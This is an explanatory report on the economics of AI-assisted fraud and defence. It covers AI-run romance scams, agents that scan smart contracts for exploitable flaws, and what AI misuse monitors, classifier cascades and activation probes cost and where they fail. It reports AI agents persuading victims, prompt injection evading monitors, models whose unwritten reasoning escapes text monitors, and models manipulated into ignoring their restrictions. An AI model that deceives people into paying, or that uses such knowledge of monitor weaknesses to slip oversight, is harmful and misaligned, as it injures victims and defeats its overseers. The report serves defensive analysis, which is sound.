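Herley had little evidence for his explanation. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counted letters sent and had no data on which ones succeeded. Beginners with little money may copy the Nigerian format because it is cheap and has worked for others, while a smaller number of better letters make most of the profit. We can't tell from the wording alone which explanation is right.

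Romance scams, in which a supposed friend or lover leads the victim into a fake investment, provide better evidence for the mechanism, though not for the letters. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations between 2022 and 2025, many of them victims of trafficking held in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Workers had to find out a target's job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations. Their team then decided whether to continue, and dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. This saved labour as Herley described, but the screening took place in conversation, after an opening message that was an ordinary text to a supposedly wrong number.

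### When an AI holds the conversation

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) took up Herley's argument in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They wrote that scams are limited by the labour of persuading people to send money, and that language models can do that work. A scammer who no longer has to ration replies can use a subtler story and pursue the much larger group of people who would never believe the Nigerian letter. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar similarly argues that people who feel safe because they can recognise a crude scam may have been safe mainly because a better one was too expensive to aim at them.

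In the invented example, this cuts the cost of a reply from $20 to 50 cents. Doubters then cost too little to be worth putting off, so the scammer switches to the letter that doesn't deter them.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model can do the persuading in a scam. They told volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46 percent of volunteers complied with the AI's request and 18 percent with the human's, and volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. Only 22 people completed the study, and the two partners recommended different apps, which could account for some of the gap. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better, and neither partner asked for money. Still, the result suggests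 that scammers don't need people for the weeks of friendly conversation.

That conversation takes up most of the labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact or built trust. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies that a worker then pasted into the chat. None described a fully automated operation. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model use. A researcher quoted by SC Media also found mostly humans on the other end of the chats, and the request for money came after about 60 exchanges. The interviews with insiders ended in 2025, before the price of small models fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, so trafficked labour may no longer be cheaper.

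Part of Herley's argument holds even if the conversation costs nothing. The insiders said that senior specialists take over once a victim is ready to invest, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work. The specialists' time is limited, and so is the supply of people willing to move stolen money through their own bank accounts, so scammers still have reason to keep poor prospects away from both. But three weeks of chat with an AI would reveal far more about a person than a reply to an absurd letter, so the screening can happen later and the first message can be as convincing as the scammer likes.

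The same change weakens Herley's proposed defence of planting false victims to waste scammers' time. Help Net Security's *The long conversations that reveal how scammers work* describes a system in which a language model plays the victim, with human reviewers at key points, and keeps scammers talking at little cost to collect data on their methods. A human scammer loses time that could have been spent on real victims, but an AI scammer loses only some tokens, unless the false victim is convincing enough to reach the specialist who handles the money.

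## What an attack run by AI costs

Besides the tokens in a conversation, a scammer who uses AI has to pay for finding targets, renting phone numbers and web domains, making attempts that fail, and turning each success into money the scammer can spend. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that when attackers automate one step, the remaining steps limit them. A gang that can write unlimited phishing messages may run out of good targets, or of skilled staff to use the stolen passwords.

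Three of these items make up the attempt cost:

a = finding a target + model use + infrastructure

Failed attempts raise the cost per success, a ÷ [p(1 − d)]. Cashing out reduces V, because launderers and other helpers take a cut.

| Part of the cost | What AI makes cheaper | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | reading profiles, or program code, in bulk | the number of targets worth attacking |
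| Model use | work that people used to do by hand | the need to pay for every attempt, including useless ones |
| Failed attempts | better models fail less often | most attempts still earn nothing |
| Infrastructure | writing fake websites and software | domains, phone numbers and accounts, which defenders keep blocking |
| Cashing out | very little | bank accounts, launderers and the people who front for them |

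### A scan of 2,849 contracts

The economics of an AI-run attack are easiest to measure with smart contracts, the programs that hold cryptocurrency, because their code is often public and a simulated theft shows how much a real one would have taken. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project backed by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, ran two AI agents in a simulator against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5.

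The researchers found their targets by filtering public data. Of the 9,437,874 contracts that appeared on one blockchain in six months, 73,542 followed a common standard for tokens. About 39,000 of those had traded in September, and 23,500 of that group had public source code. Of these, 2,849 had at least $1,000 available to trade. Scanning all 9.4 million contracts with GPT-5 at the same price per run would have cost about $11.5 million.

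Running GPT-5, the cheaper of the two agents, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated theft. GPT-5 therefore cost $1,738 per flaw and took an average of $1,847 from each, for a simulated profit of $109 per flaw.

In the report's symbols, a is $1.22 and p is 2 in 2,849, or 0.07 percent. No monitor was in place, so d is zero. The average scan brought in $1.30 and cost $1.22, leaving the attacker a margin of 8 cents per contract. If the two successful scans cost about the same as the others, they account for $2.44 of the total, and the other $3,474 or so was spent on 2,847 scans that found nothing.

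Two flaws are too few to show that such a scan is reliably profitable. A second scan of the same size, with the same odds, could easily have found none, or four. With only one flaw of average value, the attacker would have lost $1,629.

Revenue also depended on timing. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much the contract held and had no meaningful link to the exploit's complexity. Other people also found both flaws. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds at risk from the $2,500 flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. An attacker with the same agent might have paid for the scan and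 been too late to exploit either flaw.

### Better targeting and cheaper tokens

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall sharply. Attackers could use a contract's history or patterns in its code to skip unpromising contracts. Newer models also need fewer tokens for a successful exploit. Across four generations of Claude models, the number fell by 70 percent on one of the researchers' figures and 66 percent on another. The table applies such changes to the GPT-5 scan.

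| Change to the scan | Cost per flaw | Net per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,738 | $109 |
| Skip half the contracts without missing a flaw | $869 | $978 |
| Use 70 percent fewer tokens on every run | $521 | $1,326 |
| Both | $261 | $1,586 |
| Rivals take one of the two flaws first | $3,476 | $1,629 loss |

Targeting helps only if the filter distinguishes flawed contracts from sound ones. Skipping half the contracts at random would halve the bill, but it would also halve the number of flaws found, on average, so the cost per flaw would stay the same.

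The 70 percent saving may also not apply to the scan. The researchers measured it on successful exploits of contracts they knew were vulnerable, while nearly all of the scan's spending went on failed runs. A better model might stop sooner on a sound contract, or it might try more approaches and cost more.

Cheaper scans would also make poorer targets profitable to attack. At $1.22 a run, with one flaw in every 1,425 contracts, an attacker has to take $1,738 from each flaw to cover the cost of finding it. If the price per run fell by 70 percent, $521 would be enough. Small contracts that had been safe because nobody could profit from scanning them would lose that protection.

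### Tests with 2026 models

Most tests published in 2026 started from contracts with known flaws, so any costs they report cover the exploit but not the search for a vulnerable contract. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, stealing $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million. Agents have clearly improved a great deal since October 2025, but the paper gives no costs, and its test included no sound contracts on which a model could waste money.

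Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report costs in *CyberChainBench*, a benchmark of real thefts. They told each agent which function was flawed and what kind of flaw it had, then asked for a working exploit. An agent using GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 a case and took $57.4 million in simulation across 200 cases. That is about $120,000 for every dollar spent on the model, compared with $1.06 in the blind scan. Part of the gap exists because the benchmark consists of contracts that somebody had already found worth robbing. Much of the rest is the cost of searching, which the benchmark leaves out.

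In the same test, price and results were only loosely connected. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at 37 cents a case, which was 78 percent of GPT-5.5's total for 15 percent of the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro took $10.7 million at $14.92 a case.

Testing a flaw that another tool already suspects falls between scanning blind and exploiting a known flaw. Zhang et al. (2026) report in *V2E* that their system took an average of 17.5 minutes and 71 cents to test each flagged flaw, including 53 cents to repair exploits that did not work at first. An attacker with a good, cheap filter might pay about this much for each contract the filter flagged.

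It would be unwise to use a success rate from any of these benchmarks in the October arithmetic. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that agents' results at detecting flaws were unstable, both on an existing benchmark and on 22 later incidents. Success also depends on how a developer publishes a contract. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), Huang, Ji and colleagues spread contracts over several blockchain addresses while keeping the source code public, and the share of flaws that three agents diagnosed correctly fell from 23.5 to 6.6 percent. At the same price per run, each correct diagnosis would cost 3.6 times as much.

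### When somebody has to check the results

A smart-contract agent can check its own work cheaply, because the simulated balance either rises or doesn't. Ordinary software rarely gives such a clear answer. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, therefore divide the cost of producing and checking reports by the number that turn out to be genuine:

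cost per confirmed flaw = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $1 each and 5 percent of them describe real flaws. If a specialist paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each report, the checking costs $50,000. Each confirmed flaw then costs $1,020, of which $20 is for the model, so a free model would save about 2 percent. Pesoli and colleagues wrote their formula for defenders, but it also applies to an attacker who can't automate the checking.

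A confirmed flaw still has to be turned into a working attack. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that in 2024 was offering $5 million to $7 million for exclusive rights to a working iPhone attack that Apple did not know about. Such an attack may need to combine several flaws and has to run reliably on a defended phone. Most criminals never buy one, since a stolen password or a known flaw in an unpatched machine is usually cheaper.

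### What a scam conversation costs

The success rate of a scam is much harder to measure than its token cost, because no simulator can show whether a real person would have sent the money.

In the romance scams described earlier, the request for money came after about 60 exchanges. Suppose each exchange is 100 tokens, half of them written by the model, and the model processes 1,600 tokens of instructions and the whole chat again before every reply. Sixty replies then use about 276,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At the September 2026 prices, this costs about 2.9 cents on GPT-6 Luna and $2.91 on GPT-6 Astra. If one conversation in a thousand ended in a payment, the model would cost $29 per victim on Luna and $2,910 on Astra. A scammer who uses phone calls also pays for synthetic speech and the phone line.

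The lengths and the one-in-a-thousand rate are invented. The nearest measurement is the trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which nearly half of the volunteers installed an app at an AI partner's request. That is far above one in a thousand, but the volunteers had already agreed to a week of chat, whereas most strangers who get a text from a wrong number don't answer. The trial gives some idea of how well a model persuades somebody who is already talking to it, but it didn't measure how many strangers the model would have to contact first.

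According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, conversation was the expensive part of a scam until it "stopped being expensive". AI can write 60 replies for 3 cents, so even trafficked workers, whom operators have to house and guard, probably won't stay cheaper for long.

Scammers rent much of what remains. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), to a US Senate committee, describes Lighthouse, a Chinese-language seller of phishing kits with hundreds of ready-made fake websites. In 20 days its customers put up about 200,000 sites, which drew well over a million potential victims. That may be as few as five visitors per site, so the sites are probably close to disposable. AI can write a page like this in minutes, but kits had already made such pages cheap to produce, and each site still needs a web address that isn't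 on a blocklist.

### What AI-assisted fraud brings in

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that scams took $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including about $3 billion that it expects to identify later. Scams that had made visible payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software and language models, took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams.

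We could expect this correlation even if the tools did nothing, because large operations have more money to spend on software and leave more payments for Chainalysis to trace. A scammer who pays for a chatbot by credit card is counted in the group without AI. Chainalysis also sells tracing software to the governments and banks it advises, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large and traceable.

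The daily figures suggest that scams with AI links earn more by taking about nine times as many payments, rather than by getting more from each one. They had a median revenue of $4,838 a day and averaged 35.1 transfers a day, against $518 and 3.89 for other scams. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 a transfer with AI and $133 without, though this is rough because it mixes a median with an average. Burns Koven concludes that AI is also making the larger scams more persuasive, but these figures give little support for that.

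The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts victims' losses instead. For the first time, it separates complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land, these made up 22,364 of about a million complaints in 2025, or 2 percent, and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses, or 4 percent. The bureau says the AI figures could be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. This is plausible because victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message.

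The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 in all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI increases losses, because the AI complaints may include a larger share of investment fraud, the most expensive crime. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI losses, or 71 percent, and the average loss in all investment fraud, with or without AI, was about $118,500.

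Even $2,910 of model use per victim is a minor expense compared with losses of that size. If scammers kept most of what investors lost, they could have afforded expensive models some time ago, and a further fall in token prices would matter less to them than finding victims and places to send the money. Cheap tokens matter more for frauds that take small sums from many people.

### Getting the money out

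A money mule is someone who lets stolen money pass through their bank account, sometimes without knowing where it came from. The FBI describes a March 2025 case in which an elderly home buyer in Missouri received a fake title company email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI's recovery team had the receiving account frozen. Its owner was the victim of another scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

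In April a city government in Oregon fell for a similar email and sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked whether the payment was genuine, and the sending bank recalled it. A better-written email would not have helped the thieves, because they had already fooled the city but had nowhere safe to receive the money.

In 2025, the recovery team tried to freeze payments in 3,900 cases, and banks stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58 percent. Losing that share more than doubles what an attacker spends for each dollar kept. But these payments were reported in time and went through institutions able to hold the money. The frozen sum equals only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the centre that year.

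Criminals spread stolen money across many accounts. The FBI says the takeover of a single bank account can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at different banks. Each account needs a holder, and freezing it can make it useless for the next theft.

Criminals can use cryptocurrency to avoid banks at first, but most eventually want ordinary money. Burns Koven describes Chinese-language laundering networks that find customers through online marketplaces, where other sellers offer fake profiles, lists of victims and AI software. When the US Treasury cut off Huione, one of the largest marketplaces, from the American financial system, many of its sellers moved elsewhere. Launderers are therefore common enough that closing one market doesn't stop the trade. AI may help them a little, for instance if face-altering software gets a false customer through a bank's identity check, but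 launderers mainly sell access to accounts and a willingness to take the risk.

### Why list prices mislead

A paying customer would owe $3,476 for the October scan. A criminal using a stolen key to someone else's AI account, like those linked to ShinyHunters, would pay nothing, because the key's owner is charged. With free tokens, the net gain per flaw in the scan would rise from $109 to $1,847, and almost any contract would be worth scanning.

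Stolen access isn't entirely free to the thief. Stealing the key takes work, and the owner may notice the charges and cancel it. The thief could also sell a working key, so using it up means losing what another criminal would have paid, as with the botnet owner who sends pharmacy spam.

Attackers can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. They then pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens, which may or may not be cheaper, and no provider can read their requests or close their account. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and V4 Pro's results suggest that attackers can forgo the most expensive models without losing much revenue. This route is not new. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) already described models built for crime, such as WormGPT, and mainstream models that criminals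 had manipulated into ignoring their restrictions.

Other omissions make laboratory figures too low. Xiao and colleagues' $3,476 covers only model use. The scan's total profit was $218, so paying a programmer $100 an hour would have used it up in a little over two hours. A launderer's cut of 6 percent of the proceeds would also have wiped it out.

A simulator also leaves out the risk of arrest. If each theft carried a 1 percent chance of a penalty equivalent to an $11,000 loss for the thief, the expected cost would be $110 and the scan would no longer pay. The actual chance depends on where the attacker lives. The FBI and its partners in India made about 175 arrests over call-centre fraud in 2025, and the bureau received more than 80,000 complaints about the crime that year. That is roughly one arrest for every 460 complaints, although one arrest may end many scams and other police forces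 make arrests too.

For some attackers, the risk matters more than the price of tokens. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, that apologised after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital. It also notes that every attempt gives defenders a chance to spot a technique and block it. For a spy service with one undisclosed flaw, another attack may cost a few dollars in tokens but risk exposing a flaw that took months to find.

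## What AI detection costs, including false alarms

A defender has to pay to inspect harmless traffic as well as attacks, and to resolve whatever the monitor flags, while an attacker pays only for attempts. AI has made inspection very cheap, so false alarms now account for much of the cost of detection.

### Tokens read and tokens written

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of a language-model monitor. Their monitors watch AI agents for misuse. An agent's work leaves a trace, which is a record of the user's messages, the agent's replies and the results its tools return. At certain points in the trace the monitor reads some or all of it, then writes a short reason and a score for how suspicious it looks. For one trace:

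cost = input price × tokens read at all checks + output price × scores per check × tokens written per score, added up over all checks

The number of scores matters because a model may score the same text differently each time. For most of their models, Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores. The formula includes the cost of reading only once per check, which is right if the five answers can share one reading.

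An email or a payment needs only one check, so the formula gives the inspection cost m directly. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) gives the cost of moderating a 1,000-byte message attached to a transaction on the Ethereum blockchain, where nobody can delete it. Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model that anyone can download, cost 0.0035 cents per message and took 0.9 seconds. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 0.45 cents, or 128 times as much, and took 6.6 seconds. Moderating a million messages would cost $35 with Gemma or $4,450 with Gemini.

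A model with a lower list price can cost more to run if it does more reasoning. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, gives the cost of running 1,378 items on each model. GPT-6 Luna cost 69 cents. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite has five times Luna's output price but cost only 73 cents, because it did no reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has less than half of Gemini's output price but cost $8.67, because it wrote about 4,900 tokens of reasoning per item.

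This reasoning may not improve detection. Pramod and colleagues compared four monitoring prompts with versions that told the model to reason step by step first. With the reasoning versions, Gemma 4 wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens and detected attacks slightly better. Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, wrote 38 to 113 times as many and detected attacks slightly worse with all four prompts.

Another way to save money is to give the monitor less to read. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a tool that condenses program files before a model checks them for malicious code. It helps with files above about 25,000 tokens, but using it on every file would raise the cost and worsen the results. Reading a 25,000-token file with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, costs only half a cent, so condensing a shorter file can save very little.

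### Why rereading a conversation costs more

Suppose a conversation has 100 messages of 100 tokens each. A monitor that checks each message separately reads 10,000 tokens, and reading them costs a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. A monitor that rereads the whole history whenever a message arrives reads 100 tokens, then 200, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 505,000. Reading those costs 5 cents on the same model. With twice as many messages, the cost doubles for the first monitor and roughly quadruples for the second.

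Luna's discount on stored input lowers this cost from 5 cents to about 0.6 cents, because only 10,000 of the 505,000 tokens are new and the rest are billed at a tenth of the normal rate. Checking only after every tenth message would also lower it to about 0.6 cents without the discount, but an agent could then send nine messages between checks, and nobody can take back data stolen in that time.

Defenders pay for monitors to reread earlier messages because an attacker can split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. In one of the benchmark's traces, the user asks an agent to draft a notice from an IT department, open an email account, send the notice to a company's employees and save the replies, which contain passwords. Pramod and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful trace higher than a randomly chosen harmless one,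 so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On traces like this, seeing the full history instead of one message raised the AUC of all nine models they tested both ways by 0.03 to 0.09.

The same full-history monitor was close to useless against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email. On Gemma 4 its AUC was 0.52. Every trace in that test contained a hidden instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignored it, and the monitor was judging the overall intention of the tasks. When Pramod and colleagues asked it about the agent's latest action instead, the AUC rose to 0.985. This also took fewer checks, because the monitor had to run only when the agent acted. A defender should therefore try rewording the question before paying for a bigger model.

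### Small monitors and large ones

Pramod and colleagues ran this better-worded monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and larger models cost more to run. The table shows the share of attacks each size caught when the monitor was allowed to flag at most 10 percent of harmless traces.

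| Model size | Harmful job split into steps | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% |

Model size made a moderate difference for split jobs and a very large one for prompt injection, where the smallest model missed more than half of the attacks. The traces are synthetic, and one Gemma model wrote nearly all of their text, so the exact rates may not hold for real agents.

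*Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) found that small models were also worse than large ones at recognising phishing websites. Running small models locally avoids token charges, which the paper puts at about $36 for the same tests on GPT-4o. Each model processed about 8 million input tokens, which would cost 80 cents on GPT-6 Luna, plus the charge for output. Saving money is now a weak reason to accept poorer detection, though keeping private data in-house may still be a good one. The small models were also limited by speed, taking several seconds per site. At five seconds each, one machine could check about 17,000 sites a day.

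A stronger model doesn't always reduce both missed misbehaviour and false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed far less misbehaviour than most open-weight models but raised somewhat more false alarms. Some weak models raised few false alarms mainly because they flagged little. Whether the stronger model is cheaper overall depends on how much a false alarm costs.

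### What a cascade saves

A cascade lets a defender use an expensive monitor without paying for it on every item. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share e of all items, then:

average cost per item = c₁ + e × c₂

This is less than c₂ whenever e is below 1 − c₁ ÷ c₂. If the cheap check costs a third as much as the expensive one, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than two thirds of the items.

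Splitting the work this way usually misses some attacks, because the expensive check never runs on what the cheap one lets through. If the first stage flags 99 percent of attacks and the second catches 95 percent of those, the two together catch about 94 percent. Operators therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage, since a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of a two-stage detection system at Anthropic that guards Claude against people who try to trick it into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10 percent of traffic to it. In units of the second stage's cost, c₂, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, which matches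 the paper's own figure.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced. A newer, more efficient second-stage model would have cut the cost threefold by itself, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by weights learned from examples and adds up the results to produce a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

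| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe screens all traffic first and passes only 5.5 percent of it to the expensive classifier. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so halving that share would roughly halve the total cost. Paid testers also found fewer serious weaknesses in this version than in the more expensive ones, although the figure for this version rests on a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts. All of the researchers work at Anthropic and were measuring their own product.

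The savings reduced a cost that was already modest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the version described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23 percent to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of that increase came from reading text, because the classifiers wrote at most one token. If the earlier system in the table also added 23 percent, the version with the probe adds about 0.8 percent.

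### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A probe costs little to run because it reuses computation the model has already done. Having a second, equally capable model read everything could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's use of probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. But probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, so a defender may have to keep paying for new training examples as use of the model changes.

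Cost is not the only reason to read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers worry about monitors that read only what a model writes, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A monitor that reads only text could therefore catch less than before at the same cost.

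Some tools for reading activations need far more compute than a probe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Monitoring needs only the first copy, but that copy is a full-sized model that writes a passage about each activation it examines. The tool would make more sense as the last stage of a cascade than the first.

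Only a company that runs the attacker's model can watch the attack this way. A mail provider sees only the finished message and has to pay for its own model to read it.

### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that a very accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99 percent of the time for both the sick and the healthy, only about 1 percent of the people who test positive are sick.

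Axelsson imagined a small office network that records a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000 raises about ten false alarms a day, so two thirds of the entries it flags come from break-ins. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2 percent of the flagged entries come from break-ins. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that rate. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that people stop trusting an alarm even when half of its warnings are real, though nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

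Half of the flagged items are malicious when (1 − q)f equals qd. When attacks are rare, this requires a false-alarm rate, f, about as low as the base rate, q. A monitor that works well on a channel where 1 percent of items are malicious may be useless on one where only one in 50,000 is.

### A million items

Suppose a channel receives a million items and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, are malicious. A monitor flags 99 percent of the malicious items and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It catches 990 malicious items, misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms, so slightly more than half of the 1,989 flagged items are harmless.

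If inspecting an item costs a tenth of a cent and resolving a flagged one costs $5, inspection comes to $1,000 and review to $9,945. That is $10,945 altogether, or about $11 per attack caught. If review costs 10 cents, the total falls to $1,199, or about $1.21 per attack. The general formula is:

cost per attack caught = m ÷ (qd) + r ÷ (share of flagged items that are malicious)

The first term here is $1.01. The second is $10.05 with expensive review and $0.20 with cheap review. The next table changes one thing at a time.

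| Change | Cost per attack caught, review at $5 | Cost per attack caught, review at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.06 | $1.21 |
| Inspection is free | $10.05 | $0.20 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | $56.46 | $2.12 |
| False-alarm rate of 10% | $510.56 | $11.20 |
| Only 0.01% of items malicious | $65.60 | $11.21 |
| 1% of items malicious | $5.60 | $0.21 |

When people do the reviewing, making inspection free would cut the defender's bill by only 9 percent, so cheaper tokens help little unless the defender also pays for a more accurate monitor. Once a review costs 10 cents, inspection is most of the bill, and making it free would cut the bill by 83 percent.

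In the last row, ten times as many attacks among the million items would halve the cost of catching each one, because a larger share of the alarms would be genuine. The total bill would still rise from $10,945 to $55,450, and a defender without enough reviewers would fall behind. Attackers can also overload reviewers on purpose by submitting junk.

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is plausible. Pramod and colleagues used it as the limit in their tests, and most of their monitors could meet it. At a limit of 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. The monitor gave its highest scores to too many harmless traces, so any threshold that excluded them would have flagged nothing.

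These rates apply to whole traces, and each check in a trace adds another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags one check in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 5 percent of traces with 50 checks. The harmless traces in the prompt-injection test were also unusually difficult because every one contained a hidden instruction.

Anthropic's production system refused only 0.05 percent of real queries, 1/200 of that limit. Its classifiers were trained for one narrow set of topics, while Pramod and colleagues mostly gave general models a short prompt. Specialised training adds a fixed cost, but on a busy channel the savings from fewer reviews could easily cover it.

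### Letting a model review the alarms

Security staff call sorting alerts "triage." Triage by a person costs $5 an alert, while a model that looked up some background and wrote a short report might cost roughly 10 cents an alert. The $1.21 figure assumes that this model never makes a mistake.

A more cautious defender would have the model dismiss the obvious false alarms and send the rest to people. Suppose it passes on 95 percent of the real attacks and 10 percent of the false alarms (invented rates). People then review about 1,040 items instead of 1,989, and the total cost, including inspection and the model's own work, falls from $10,945 to about $6,400. But the model also dismisses about 50 real attacks, so the defender comes out ahead only if the average missed attack costs less than roughly $92.

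The saving also depends on the reviewing model and the monitor making different mistakes. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors for false alarms on traces in which the agent recognised a harmful request and refused it at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these traces, usually because of something earlier in the conversation. They almost never flagged the refusal itself, so a second model that looked at how the conversation ended might correctly dismiss the alarm.

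Adding a reviewer that is asked about the overall intention of the tasks would cost money and probably confirm the false alarm. On most models, the monitor that was asked this question scored the refusal message 8 or more out of 10. When an agent explains that it is declining because a request looks like fraud, such a monitor treats the explanation as further evidence of fraud.

Two findings suggest that combining different kinds of monitors helps avoid spending money on several that make the same mistakes. Koran and colleagues, cited by Pramod and colleagues, found that combining three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as combining three copies of one. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two classifiers, and that the probe and classifier worked better together.

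### Blocking honest customers

A card payment can't wait for an analyst, unlike the flagged items discussed so far, which could be held for review at no cost. The customer is at the till or on a checkout page, so the bank has to approve or decline the payment based on the monitor's output. This replaces the cost of review with the cost of turning away honest customers.

Suppose the million items are card payments of $100 each, and the bank declines everything the monitor flags, including 999 honest purchases. If the shop makes $20 on a sale and half of these customers pay some other way, each wrong decline costs the shop $10 on average. The shops lose $9,990, almost exactly what human review would have cost. If one in 20 of these customers also stops using the card, and each was worth $400 to the bank, the bank loses another $19,980. Each fraud caught then costs about $31 instead of $11.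 These amounts are invented, but they show why a bank can't judge a fraud monitor by its computing bill. A bank that counted only its own losses would leave out the shops' $9,990 and might decline too many payments.

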